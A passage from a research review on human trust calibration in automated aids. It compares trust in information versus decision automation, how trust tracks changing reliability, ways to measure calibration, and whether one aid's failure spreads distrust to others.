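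Akash and colleagues also argue that well-calibrated trust matters more for decision and action automation than for information automation, because people must either accept or reject what the system proposes. This reasonably explains why mistaken trust in a recommendation can do harm. But it concerns the consequences of trust, and people could trust an aid's analysis as much as its recommendations.

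How much people rely on an aid is better evidence of a change in their trust in one function than of a difference in trust between two functions. If people start accepting more of the same aid's recommendations while their workload and the penalties for mistakes stay the same, greater trust and lower self-confidence are both plausible explanations. Comparing reliance on an analysis with reliance on a recommendation is harder, because the two usually differ in how easily people can check them and in how much harm an unchecked error does. Even after matching these conditions, a researcher would need separate trust ratings to know whether a remaining difference in reliance came from trust.

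## Judging everyday devices from short stories

Pak and colleagues collected separate trust ratings for information automation and decision automation in an online survey about everyday devices. Participants only read about the devices, so the survey measured trust and not reliance. The researchers recruited civilian students, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and older adults with an average age of about 70, so they could ask whether people in general trust the two functions differently or only some people do.

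### Sixteen stories

Each participant read 16 stories in random order, one for each combination of four domains, two functions (information or decision automation) and two levels of reliability. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the character should trust the technology.

In a story representing reliable decision automation, Jean receives a pacemaker that adjusts her heart rate to her activity, and six months later she has had no problems. Another story represents unreliable information automation with a weather radio that should warn a rancher named Jack of storms within 15 miles but sounds an alarm for one more than 500 miles away.

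| Domain | Information automation | Decision automation |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | Spell checker, weather radio | Video recorder, auto-correct |
| Banking | Online account balance, cash machine | Automatic bill payment, automatic transfers to savings |
| Transportation | Blind spot alert, speed limit alert | Automatic braking, GPS navigation |
| Health | Blood pressure cuff, blood glucose meter | Pacemaker, insulin pump |

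In a pilot test, students correctly identified each story's domain, function and relative reliability. Both functions had equal numbers of reliable and unreliable devices, so a reader who cared only about reliability would have given the two functions the same average rating.

### One group behind each difference

Participants rated their trust in information automation at 5.1 on average and their trust in decision automation at 4.3. Pak and colleagues had predicted the opposite, citing the targeting experiment. Partial eta squared was 0.42, meaning that the automation's function accounted for 42% of the variation left after setting aside the other factors in the analysis. By convention, values above 0.14 are considered large.

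The averages for each group show that this difference came entirely from the cadets.

| Group | Information | Decision | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Cadets | 5.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Older adults | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Everyone | 5.1 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 4.3 |

Neither students nor older adults rated the two functions significantly differently. Without the cadets, the averages would be about 4.7 for information automation and 4.8 for decision automation.

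The overall effect of reliability also came from one group, the students, who rated reliable devices 2.1 points higher than unreliable ones. Cadets and older adults showed no significant difference. The device's function affected the cadets' trust but not the students'.

The gap between the cadets' trust in information automation and in decision automation was widest for health devices. They rated the blood pressure cuff and glucose meter 6.2 on average, their highest rating for information automation in any domain, and the pacemaker and insulin pump 2.7, their lowest for decision automation.

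The published averages conflict with the reported finding that older adults trusted decision automation more than information automation in banking. Older adults' trust averaged 4.0 for banking devices overall and 4.5 for the information devices, which implies 3.5 for the decision devices.

### Whether reliability mattered equally for both functions

The interaction between reliability and function bears most directly on calibration by function, because it shows whether reliability affected trust more for one function than for the other. The interaction was statistically significant (F = 13.09), but its partial eta squared was only 0.08. Pak and colleagues followed up unplanned interactions only when partial eta squared exceeded 0.14, so they did not analyze the direction of the effect. They also did not report average trust for each of the four combinations of reliability and function, which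 would show the direction.

The size of the interaction can still be worked out from the published analysis. Let *D* be the difference between the effect of reliability on trust in information automation and its effect on trust in decision automation. In this design, the interaction's sum of squares (the amount of variation it accounts for) is approximately the number of participants times *D*². The published sum of squares is 17.30 and the analysis included 146 people, so

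*D* = √(17.30 / 146) ≈ 0.34.

Reliability raised average trust by about 0.8 points overall. Average trust must therefore have risen with reliability for both functions, by about 1.0 point for one and 0.6 for the other, though the published figures do not show which was which.

The groups also differed in this respect, but the analysis limits how large the difference could be. For students, the effects of reliability on trust in the two functions could have differed by at most about 0.7 points. Since reliability raised their trust by 2.1 points on average, it must have raised it by at least 1.7 points for each function. By the same calculation, reliability raised cadets' trust by at most about 0.1 points for either function. So for both information and decision automation, the students' trust followed reliability and the cadets' did not.

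These figures are averages across the four domains. The interaction varied among domains, so reliability may have mattered much more for some devices than for others.

### What else differed between the stories

No device appeared in both a reliable and an unreliable version, or as both information and decision automation. Both health-decision devices were attached to the body, so the cadets' low rating for health decisions may reflect a dislike of such devices. Students read the same stories but showed no overall gap between functions, so this explanation would hold only if the two groups felt differently about the devices themselves. The interaction between reliability and function may also reflect differences between devices, because each of the four averages behind it comes from a different set of four devices.

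A better test would compare versions of the same device. One version of a glucose monitor could report the wearer's blood sugar, a second could recommend a dose of insulin, and a third could inject it. Each version would appear in one story where it works and one where it fails.

The third version matters because most of the "decision" devices in the survey act on their own. The pacemaker changes the heart rate, the brakes stop the car, and the bank's software pays the bill. Only GPS navigation mainly makes recommendations, which a person can ignore. Several of the information devices mostly report a measurement or a balance, and Pak and colleagues describe the weather radio as information acquisition. The cadets' ratings are therefore better evidence of distrust in devices that act on their own than of distrust in recommendations. They provide little evidence about trust in information analysis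 in the narrower sense.

The stories also gave readers very little evidence of reliability. Readers cannot tell from one false alarm how often a weather radio is wrong, and they learn little about how often pacemakers fail from six good months with one. Readers who already had a firm opinion of a device, as many older adults may have had of glucose meters, could reasonably discount this evidence. Each story also had only one rating, so the survey could not separate doubts about a device's readings from doubts about what the device did with them.

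Participants also judged what someone else should do. A participant might say that Jean should trust her pacemaker because she has no practical alternative, yet feel uneasy about having one themselves. *Anthropomorphic Interfaces on Automation Trust, Dependence, and Performance*, Pak's 2015 final report on the Air Force grant that also funded this survey, acknowledges that trust ratings may not match behavior, but cites earlier research in which the two were strongly correlated.

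### Inconsistencies in the published figures

The article is inconsistent about which devices were reliable. Its text gives the pacemaker and the weather radio as examples of high and low reliability, respectively, but its table lists them the other way round. Swapped row labels would explain both mismatches. An error in the table seems more likely than one in the data, because otherwise the students would have trusted the failing devices much more than the working ones.

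A smaller problem is that the text gives a sample size of 146, but the groups of 53 cadets, 59 students and 36 older adults add up to 148. The statistical tests imply that the analysis included only 51 cadets, and leaving out two people could not have produced a gap of 2.3 points.

A more important oddity is that the cadets' averages by function closely resemble the students' averages by reliability. Cadets gave information automation an average of 5.8 (SD 1.2) and decision automation 3.5 (SD 1.8). Students gave reliable devices 5.6 (SD 1.4) and unreliable ones 3.5 (SD 1.8). The other two pairs of averages are also similar, at 4.5 and 4.8 for the cadets' ratings by reliability and 4.5 and 4.6 for the students' ratings by function.

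The cadets' results look much as they would if the labels for function and reliability had been swapped in their data. If the labels were swapped, the cadets judged the devices much as the students did. Nothing in the article shows that this happened, and the resemblance may be a coincidence. The cadets' average rating for each of the 16 stories would show whether the labels were swapped. Until someone checks, the survey is weak support for the claim that soldiers distrust automated decisions.

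### Military culture as an explanation

Pak and colleagues accept the cadets' results and attribute them partly to military culture. They suggest that cadets treat automation as a teammate, and that military organizations require people to trust teammates and authority. This could explain why the cadets' trust did not fall when devices failed, but not their low ratings for decision automation, because a habit of trusting teammates should have raised those too.

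They offer other reasons for the low ratings. Decision automation tends to be harder to understand, and cadets may have encountered it in combat training systems, where mistakes have grave consequences. But the survey did not measure discipline, attitudes to authority or experience with military systems. Age is an unlikely explanation because the cadets and students were about the same age, but they came from different institutions and may have differed in other ways. The two groups did, however, score nearly the same on a questionnaire about complacency toward automation (51.6 and 51.5 on a scale from 16 to 80).

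A later survey by the same team gives little support to the idea that cadets know more about advanced technology in general. *Evaluating Attitudes and Experience With Emerging Technology in Cadets and Civilian Undergraduates* (Pak, Rovira and colleagues, 2017) found that cadets and civilian students were both unfamiliar with emerging consumer technologies. Cadets had slightly less experience than the civilian students with mobile technology, virtual reality, social media and entertainment technology. These findings do not show whether cadets have more experience with combat systems.

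Newer evidence from West Point also conflicts with the idea that cadets ignore reliability. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

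Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not. The public's rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Participants could check the answer themselves on the easier trials. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, compared with 9.0% for the public. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they failed to follow correct AI advice.

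Part of the cadets' advantage may come from skill, since they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52% for the public, and so had less reason to change their answers. However, a statistical model that adjusted for practice scores still found them less likely to follow wrong advice. The public's data came from 2022 and the cadets' from 2025, when people had more experience with AI. The two studies also differed in what they measured. Kahn and colleagues measured behavior after a description of testing, whereas the story survey measured trust after a success or failure. Kahn and colleagues' results do not rule out the earlier finding, but they make it harder to believe that West Point's culture prevents cadets from paying attention to reliability.

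The older adults' insensitivity to reliability may not be general either. Pak describes another short-scenario study in which 27 people aged 65 to 79 watched slide shows of robots doing household tasks. They rated the capabilities of reliable robots at 31.5 and those of unreliable robots at 24.2. They were rating capability rather than trust, but the difference shows that older adults can respond to reliability in a brief scenario.

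### Severity of failure as an explanation

The cadets rated health decisions very low, so Pak and colleagues suggested that people distrust automated decisions most when a failure would be severe. They counted both health and transportation as high-severity domains because failures in either could injure or kill someone. However, the cadets' transportation ratings do not fit this explanation well. Those ratings averaged 4.6 overall and 5.4 for information automation, which implies about 3.8 for decision automation. This 1.6-point gap between information and decision automation is smaller than the cadets' average gap of 2.3, even though the transportation decision devices included automatic brakes.

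The other groups' ratings do not fit the severity explanation either. Students and older adults both trusted transportation devices more than banking devices, and older adults gave transportation their highest ratings, at 6.3 for both functions. Pak and colleagues suggest that older people welcome technology that helps them keep driving and stay independent. If so, severity alone cannot explain the ratings.

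Research on military AI provides more support for an effect of severity. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a replica of an AI system for choosing targets. They tended to resist the system's advice, especially when an attack could cause high collateral damage. Explanations from the system reduced this resistance.

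*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a 2023 survey experiment in which senior American officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal and when humans kept some control over it. The second finding suggests a different reason for the cadets' ratings, since most of the decision devices in the stories acted without asking for approval. The pacemaker and insulin pump involve both severe harm and loss of control, so the two are hard to separate in the cadets' survey. A story about an insulin pump that needs its owner's approval before each dose would keep the danger of a wrong dose but give the owner a chance to prevent it.

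## Aids that identify or detect: does trust follow reliability as it changes?

A story about one success or failure gives a reader little evidence of how reliable a device is. People who use an aid for dozens or hundreds of trials get much more evidence, and researchers can ask about their trust as they go. The experiments below took this approach with aids that give a single output, such as "this image is mostly blue" or "there is a mine here." Participants had only one function to trust, so these experiments are a simpler test of whether trust follows reliability.

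### An aid that improves and an aid that gets worse

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked people whether images made of blue and orange squares contained more blue or more orange. The colors were in a ratio of 51 to 49, so the task was hard. Participants gave a first answer, saw the aid's recommendation, and then kept or changed their answer.

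After 25 practice trials without the aid, each participant completed six blocks of 50 trials. For one group, the aid's reliability rose by 10 percentage points per block, from 50% (no better than chance) to 100%. For the other group, it fell from 100% to 50%. Every ten trials, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they could trust the system, on a sliding scale from 0 to 100.

The researchers recruited 139 people online and analyzed data from 80, 40 in each group. They excluded the others because their first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time, which suggested they were not paying attention. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups or change significantly over the six blocks in either group.

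Holland and colleagues also measured dependence, a form of reliance they defined as how often participants switched to the aid's answer when it contradicted their first one. Dependence rose by about 2 percentage points per block in the group whose aid improved and fell by about 3 in the group whose aid got worse. These estimated trends differed significantly from each other (p < 0.001), although neither was significant alone. Over the whole experiment, dependence therefore changed by only about 10 to 15 points, while reliability changed by 50.

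Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust. Dependence may even have changed without any change in how participants regarded the aid. If an aid is always right about questions with two possible answers, a person disagrees with it only after making a mistake, and was probably less sure of that answer than usual.

Suppose that a participant's first answers are right 75% of the time. In a disagreement, the participant switches 50% of the time after a wrong first answer and 30% of the time after a right one. With an aid that is right half the time, only a quarter of disagreements follow a wrong first answer, so the participant switches in

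(0.25 × 0.50) + (0.75 × 0.30) = 0.35, or 35%, of them.

With a perfect aid, the participant switches 50% of the time. Dependence is 15 percentage points higher, about as much as it changed in the experiment, although the participant trusts the aid no more than before.

Participants also had little chance to learn how reliable the aid was. Nobody told them which answers were correct, so they could judge the aid only by how often it agreed with them. The participant in the example would agree with the 50% reliable aid on half the trials and with the perfect aid on 75%. Each 10-point rise in reliability would add only two or three agreements to a block of 50 trials, and chance alone would typically change the number of agreements by three or four.

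### Trust after a bad start

Another experiment from the same laboratory at Dalhousie University, published in *Human Factors* in 2024, used almost the same task and the same two reliability schedules. The main difference was that participants saw the aid's recommendation before the image and answered only once. The 98 participants again rated their trust every ten trials and received no feedback.

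This time trust did change, but it fell in both groups, which Holland and colleagues describe as contrary to expectations. In the group whose aid got worse, trust did not fall at first but later declined. In the group whose aid improved, trust fell steadily, even as the aid became nearly perfect. This group's answers still became more accurate, which suggests that participants were using the aid's advice.

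Participants who averaged everything they had seen would not have responded this way. The improving aid's average reliability to date rose from 50% after the first block to 75% after the last, so such a participant who expected a very good aid might have lowered that expectation early on but should have raised it later.

The researchers then gave 49 new participants an aid that was 70% reliable at first, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Trust rose over the first four blocks and then leveled off. The researchers concluded that trust is hard to rebuild after early experience of low reliability, and advised designers to release an aid only once it is reasonably reliable.

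The advice is sensible, but the comparison behind it is weaker than it looks. The researchers recruited the 70% group later instead of randomly assigning people to start at 50% or 70% reliability. In the first block, the 70% group also trusted its aid less than the 50% group did, even though its aid was more reliable. Part of the later difference may therefore come from who was in each group or how much they trusted the aid at the start.

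### A rating after every trial

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, found a much closer relationship between trust and reliability. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then completed 40 trials. In each trial, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from the aid and gave a final answer. They then learned whether their final answer was right and, because there were only two options, could tell whether the aid had been right. After each trial they rated their trust from 0 to 100.

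Participants completed a questionnaire about their general propensity to trust machines, then each used an aid with a fixed reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%. After the last trial, average trust was 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6, respectively. In a regression, trust was 1.32 points higher for each additional percentage point of reliability and 0.45 points higher for each additional point on the questionnaire. Someone who scored 20 points higher on the questionnaire would therefore end with about 9 more points of trust in the same aid, about as much as 7 more percentage points of reliability would add.

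The trial-by-trial ratings show how these differences built up. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, depending on the participant's own answers, while a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. If a typical gain is 1.5 points and a typical loss 4.3, gains and losses balance when the aid is right about 74% of the time. This figure is rough, because the averages combine all three groups and a rating near 100 has little room to rise. Similarly, Yu et al. (2019) found that trust rose during interactions with systems more than 70% accurate and fell with less accurate ones.

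A balance point near 74% could help explain the Dalhousie results. The aid that started at 50% reliability was below that level for its first three blocks, while the aid that started at 70% passed it in the second. The balance point would not explain why trust in the aid that started at 50% kept falling even when it was right 90% or 100% of the time.

In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, trust also depended partly on the consequences of each recommendation. When participants' first answer was right and the aid's recommendation was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the aid and 3.7 if they kept their own answer. A correct recommendation raised trust more when it helped participants correct a wrong first answer than when it confirmed a right one.

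### Why the results differ

Yang and colleagues compared people who each used an aid with constant reliability, and each final rating reflected 40 trials with the same aid. Their experiment shows that people who use a more reliable aid end up trusting it more, but not that one person's trust will follow an aid that improves or gets worse. The Dalhousie experiments tested whether it does.

Feedback is probably just as important. Yang and colleagues' participants could tell after every trial whether the aid had been right, while the Dalhousie participants never could. An experiment that combines feedback with changing reliability can help distinguish between these explanations.

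Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, analyzed data from 240 students in three such experiments. The students classified ships with an aid whose reliability, in most conditions, shifted without warning. After each classification, they learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. With this feedback, their estimates moved, on average, toward the aid's actual reliability, but lagged behind it and did not fully reach it.

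Strickland and colleagues compared several mathematical models of how the students learned. A simple one, the delta rule, adjusts the estimate after each trial in proportion to its error:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate).

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the learning rate α sets how much each trial changes the estimate. After reliability changes, the estimate moves halfway to the new level in about 23 trials if α is 0.03 and about 69 if α is 0.01.

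The model that fitted best overall runs a slow and a fast version of this rule at once. It normally uses the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two are far apart. Across conditions, the average slow rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 and the average fast rate from 0.11 to 0.44. At a fast rate of 0.38, a single error would cut an estimate of 90% to 56%. The best-fitting model varied from student to student, so an average curve may describe few people well.

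Because the latest trial strongly influences trust ratings, their timing matters. A rating just after an error may be far lower than one from a few trials earlier. Holland and colleagues collected five ratings per block, which smooths out these swings but may also hide them. Yang and colleagues' regression used each person's rating after the fortieth trial, which the most recent success or failure could have strongly affected.

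Earlier experience can influence ratings for much longer. The original account of two of the ship experiments, *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability*, reports that a period of low reliability reduced people's estimates even after reliability became high. Starting with a good aid can also lower later ratings. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged an aid that had dropped from perfect to 80% reliability as less reliable than one that had been at 80% all along.

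People's expectations may affect how their trust responds to changes in reliability. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), 225 participants searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an aid whose reliability rose from 60% to 80%, fell from 100% to 80%, or stayed at 80%. Wischnewski and colleagues report that people with high expectations of machines adjusted their trust more appropriately than others when the aid improved, but not when it declined.

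Some changes are simply hard to notice. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analyzed an experiment in which 60 people used an aid to inspect phone screens for scratches. The participants first learned how reliable the aid was, then pressed a button if they thought it had become worse. In each scenario its reliability stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 points. The researchers estimated how large a drop would lead to a report half the time:

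| Trials completed | Starting at 75% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The estimates for 20 trials go beyond the largest drop in the experiment, so they are uncertain. The figure of 2.5 points also overstates how perceptive people were. According to Tan and colleagues' coefficients, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a decline within 100 trials even when an aid that started at 75% had not changed.

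In the Dalhousie experiments, reliability changed in steps of 10 percentage points, with at least 50 trials between steps. A 10-point change is near the smallest that people noticed in the phone experiment, where their task included watching for a decline. Still, the aid that started at 50% eventually improved by 50 points, so the size of the steps can't fully explain why trust in it didn't rise.

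### Three ways to assess calibration

Suppose that someone uses an aid for four blocks and estimates after each block how often it was right.

| Actual reliability | Estimated reliability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | +28 |
| 60% | 82% | +22 |
| 70% | 86% | +16 |
| 80% | 90% | +10 |

This person overestimates the aid's reliability in every block, but the correlation between actual and estimated reliability is still 1, the highest possible value, because the four points lie on a straight line. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would wrongly conclude that the person was perfectly calibrated.

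The slope of the line shows how much the estimate changes when reliability changes. Here,

estimated reliability = 58 + 0.4 × actual reliability,

with both in percentage points. The slope of 0.4 means that the person's estimate rises by only 4 points when reliability rises by 10. A slope of 1 would mean that the estimate changed by the right amount, but it could still be 15 points too high in every block. In the terms introduced earlier, the slope concerns resolution.

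The absolute gap is the distance between each estimate and the true value, and here it averages 19 points. Researchers need to ignore the signs before averaging, or a 20-point overestimate and a 20-point underestimate would cancel out. They also need to report the signs separately, because overtrust and distrust cause different problems.

Someone can also have a small gap without following the aid's performance. For example, a second person who answers 65% after every block would have a slope of 0 but an average absolute gap of only 10 points, about half the first person's.

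These measures differ in Yang and colleagues' data. Their test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.5 between reliability and final trust, after adjusting for propensity to trust. The correlation is moderate because people who used equally reliable aids gave very different ratings. But the slope is 1.32, so trust rose by more than one point for each one-point rise in reliability. If trust ratings were percentages, average trust would also be 13, 6 and 8 points below the reliability of the three aids.

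But trust ratings are not percentages, and how much people appear to undertrust an aid can depend on the questionnaire. After the task, the same participants completed the 12-item Trust in Automation scale and an older scale by Muir and Moray. The slopes were 0.77 and 1.00, respectively. People who used the 90% reliable aid rated their trust in it at 81.6 on average after the last trial, but their average scores on the two questionnaires were 64.9 and 72.1.

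Asking people to estimate reliability, as Strickland and colleagues did, avoids the problem of units, but the estimates may still partly reflect trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 people in the UK judged 15 predictions by an AI system about skin lesions. They rated their trust in each prediction and its trustworthiness, and estimated its accuracy, but had difficulty distinguishing the three. Their judgments did not become progressively better calibrated to the system's actual performance over the 15 cases.

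### When a detection is also a decision

The aid in these experiments was in effect recommending a decision, although identifying a color or a familiar picture seems to be information analysis. Its assessment, such as "mostly blue", was also the answer that participants had to give, so once they accepted it, they had nothing left to choose.

Whether a detection aid counts as information analysis or decision selection depends on how much choice the operator still has after accepting its output. A sonar operator who is warned that there may be a mine ahead can look again, send an underwater vehicle or change course. The aid has supplied an analysis, and the operator selects the action. If standing orders require the ship to turn at every alarm, the alarm in effect selects the action, even though the software and its reliability are the same.

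Detection aids also involve a decision. An aid usually scores how much each image resembles a mine and reports a mine when the score passes a threshold. The analysis determines how well the scores separate mines from rocks. Choosing the threshold requires judging how bad missing a mine is compared with stopping for a rock.

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, changed the aid's threshold while keeping its overall reliability at 83%. Seventy people, mostly students, searched sonar images for mines, and half of the images contained one. Each participant used the aid at two settings, for 100 images each. The first five rows of the table describe the aid's performance at the two settings, and the last two can be calculated from them.

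| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mines found | 39 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Mines missed | 11 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| False alarms | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Correct "no mine" | 44 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Right overall | 83% | 83% |
| Right when it reports a mine | 87% | 79% |
| Right when it reports no mine | 80% | 88% |

The aid makes 17 errors at either setting, but misses and false alarms matter differently to a ship. If missing a mine does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the errors at the first setting do 11 × 20 + 6 = 226 units of harm, compared with 112 at the second. If both errors do the same harm, the settings are equally good. Overall reliability can be even more misleading outside the laboratory, where mines are rare. If only one image in 100 contained a mine, an aid that never reported any would be 99% reliable even though it missed every mine.

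Average trust, measured with the Trust in Automation scale, did not differ significantly between the settings. It was higher among the half of participants whom the researchers had told about each setting and its false alarm rate, even though the script overstated the rate for the second setting. Participants were told that false alarms occurred on 24% of trials, but they occurred on 24% of the images without a mine, or 12% of all images.

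As in the color experiment, behavior changed although trust did not. Uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine when the aid was set to give more alarms, even though mines were no more common. Informed participants' willingness stayed about the same.

The constant trust scores fit the aid's constant overall reliability, but a single score could miss two opposite changes in trust that cancel out. A well-calibrated user should trust an alarm less, and a report of "no mine" more, in the second setting than in the first.

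A newer experiment suggests that people can respond differently to an aid's alarms and its silence. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (2026), Jackson, Sato and colleagues gave 68 people an aid that warned of drone collisions. Some versions tended to miss dangers and others to give false alarms. The researchers made the two kinds of error equally noticeable, and trust fell by similar amounts with both. But participants acted on alarms more often when the aid tended to miss dangers, and accepted its silence more often when it tended to give false alarms.

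People should respond to the two kinds of aid in this way, but the overall trust ratings did not reveal it. Knocton and colleagues could have looked for a similar difference in trust by asking participants separately how often the aid was right when it reported a mine and when it did not. For the setting with fewer false alarms, the correct answers would have been 87% and 80%.

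## Several aids on one display: does one aid's failure lower trust in the others?

Pilots and plant operators often watch several aids at once, some more reliable than others. When one aid fails repeatedly, they may lose some trust in that aid alone or start to doubt the others too.

Researchers call trust component-specific when people judge each aid on its own record. They call it system-wide when people treat the aids as a unit, so that one aid's failures lower their trust in all of them.

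Suppose one aid is right 100% of the time and another 75%. A person with fully component-specific trust would expect those rates. A person who completely pooled the two records would expect 87.5% from both, which is 12.5 points too low for the better aid and too high for the worse one. Overestimating the worse aid may be more dangerous, because it could lead the person to follow an aid that is wrong a quarter of the time.

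### Two, four and eight gauges

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested the two hypotheses with 36 participants. Each participant did a tracking task that simulated flying an unmanned aircraft while watching two gauges for failures. Each gauge had its own aid, which participants could agree with or ignore. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, according to the description of the journal version of this work by Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate of reliability, and a poor aid reduced their trust in a perfect one.

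With two gauges, the poor aid made up half the system. Rice and Geels later used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids, and dropped the tracking task. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight gauges, with one aid right 70% of the time and seven always right. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark published a journal article on the same design that year. Distrust still spread to the perfect aids.

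The table shows what complete pooling would do on displays like these, each with one poor aid. The figures are calculated from the aids' reliabilities, not from participants' ratings.

| | Two gauges | Four gauges | Eight gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the poor aid | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| Average of all the aids | 87.5% | 92.5% | 96.3% |
| Perfect aids underrated by | 12.5 points | 7.5 points | 3.8 points |
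| Poor aid overrated by | 12.5 points | 22.5 points | 26.3 points |

If people average across the aids, trust in each perfect aid should fall less on a display with more aids. If it fell as much with eight aids as with two, people would more likely be losing confidence in the display as a whole. The conference abstracts give the direction of the effect but not its size, so they do not show which happened.

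Tunstall and colleagues also compared false alarms with missed failures. Both made people less willing to act on the perfect aids' alarms and to assume nothing was wrong when those aids gave no alarm, but false alarms had the larger effect. This may be because false alarms were easier to notice. When Jackson and colleagues made the two kinds of error equally noticeable in their drone experiment, trust in the aid that made the errors fell by similar amounts with both.

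Much of this evidence for "system-wide trust" is about reliance rather than trust. Rice and colleagues note that the effect was first found in behavioral data, and several of the experiments counted how often participants agreed with each aid. People who have to check one gauge because its aid is poor may also glance at the gauge next to it. If they check the second gauge on half of the trials and misread it on a tenth of those, their agreement with its aid falls to 95%, even if the aid is perfect and they trust it as much as before.

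Rice and colleagues asked about trust directly in two online surveys. In one, 94 people imagined a flight, and some of them read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Everyone then rated their trust in the automated oxygen masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video monitor from −3 to +3. In the other, 120 people imagined driving a rental car and rated their trust in five of its systems. For some of them, the car had a faulty low-fuel light. In both surveys, average trust was much lower among people whose scenario included a failure (partial eta squared 0.37 and 0.33).

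However, those averages include the device that failed. A drop of four points for the masks alone would lower the average for all five devices by 0.8. The size of the drop also varied greatly between devices, and the statistical tests that Rice and colleagues report do not examine the four working devices separately. An earlier survey of European participants, also about oxygen masks, supports their case, as they describe a clear drop for every device.

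Age, gender, income and experience with automation did not predict who lost trust in the working devices. The only predictor was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail, which accounted for 21% of the variation in the flight survey and 18% in the car survey.

### When distrust stayed with the faulty part

Earlier experiments on process control had found that distrust spread less. In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray report two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated plant and could take over from its automation. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems.

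In Lee and Moray's study, operators ran a simulated pasteurization plant with three subsystems, each of which they could control manually or automatically. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) explain in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* that one subsystem sometimes failed while the other two worked perfectly, and that trust in one subsystem could change without trust in the others changing.

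Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that distrust lasted beyond the fault that caused it, extending over several trials. Trust, self-confidence and individual biases together accounted for 61% to 86% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers.

Lopez and colleagues suggest two reasons why the plant experiments differ from the gauge experiments. Lee and Moray's experiments lasted several days, while most later ones gave students less than an hour with an unfamiliar system. Many of the later tasks were also demanding, which may have left participants little time to decide how to treat each aid. A third possibility is that the plant's controllers were easier to tell apart than the gauges' aids, which all did the same job. Later experiments that made aids easier to tell apart, described below, had mixed results.

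*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that Lyons and colleagues put 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator, where each supervised four drones in six scenarios. According to *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* (Mator and Piper), in each of four scenarios one drone lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the error before a controller told them about it. At the end of each scenario, they rated their trust and chose one drone to attack a target.

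The faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others. That may reflect their expertise, but the fault was brief and the sample small. With 13 people, a comparison of average ratings has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations. A general loss of trust would not show in the pilots' choice of drone, because a pilot who had come to doubt all four still had to pick one. Lyons told Dolan that the result needs replication with other people and in other settings.

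### When one aid's failure is evidence about another

People are sometimes right to trust one aid less after another fails. The two aids may share a sensor or software, and a fault in the shared part can make both wrong. The same maker may also have built both carelessly. If the aids have nothing in common, one aid's errors are no reason to doubt the other.

A simple model shows how much difference a shared part can make. Suppose that two aids read the same sensor, which has a 10% chance of being faulty. Each aid is right 98% of the time with a sound sensor and 60% with a faulty one. Before seeing either aid at work, a user should expect each to be right

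(0.9 × 0.98) + (0.1 × 0.60) = 0.94, or 94%, of the time.

Now the first aid makes an error. The probability that the sensor is faulty rises to

(0.1 × 0.40) / (0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.69.

The user should now expect the second aid to be right 72% of the time, although it has never made a mistake. If each aid had its own sensor, the estimate for the second aid would stay at 94%.

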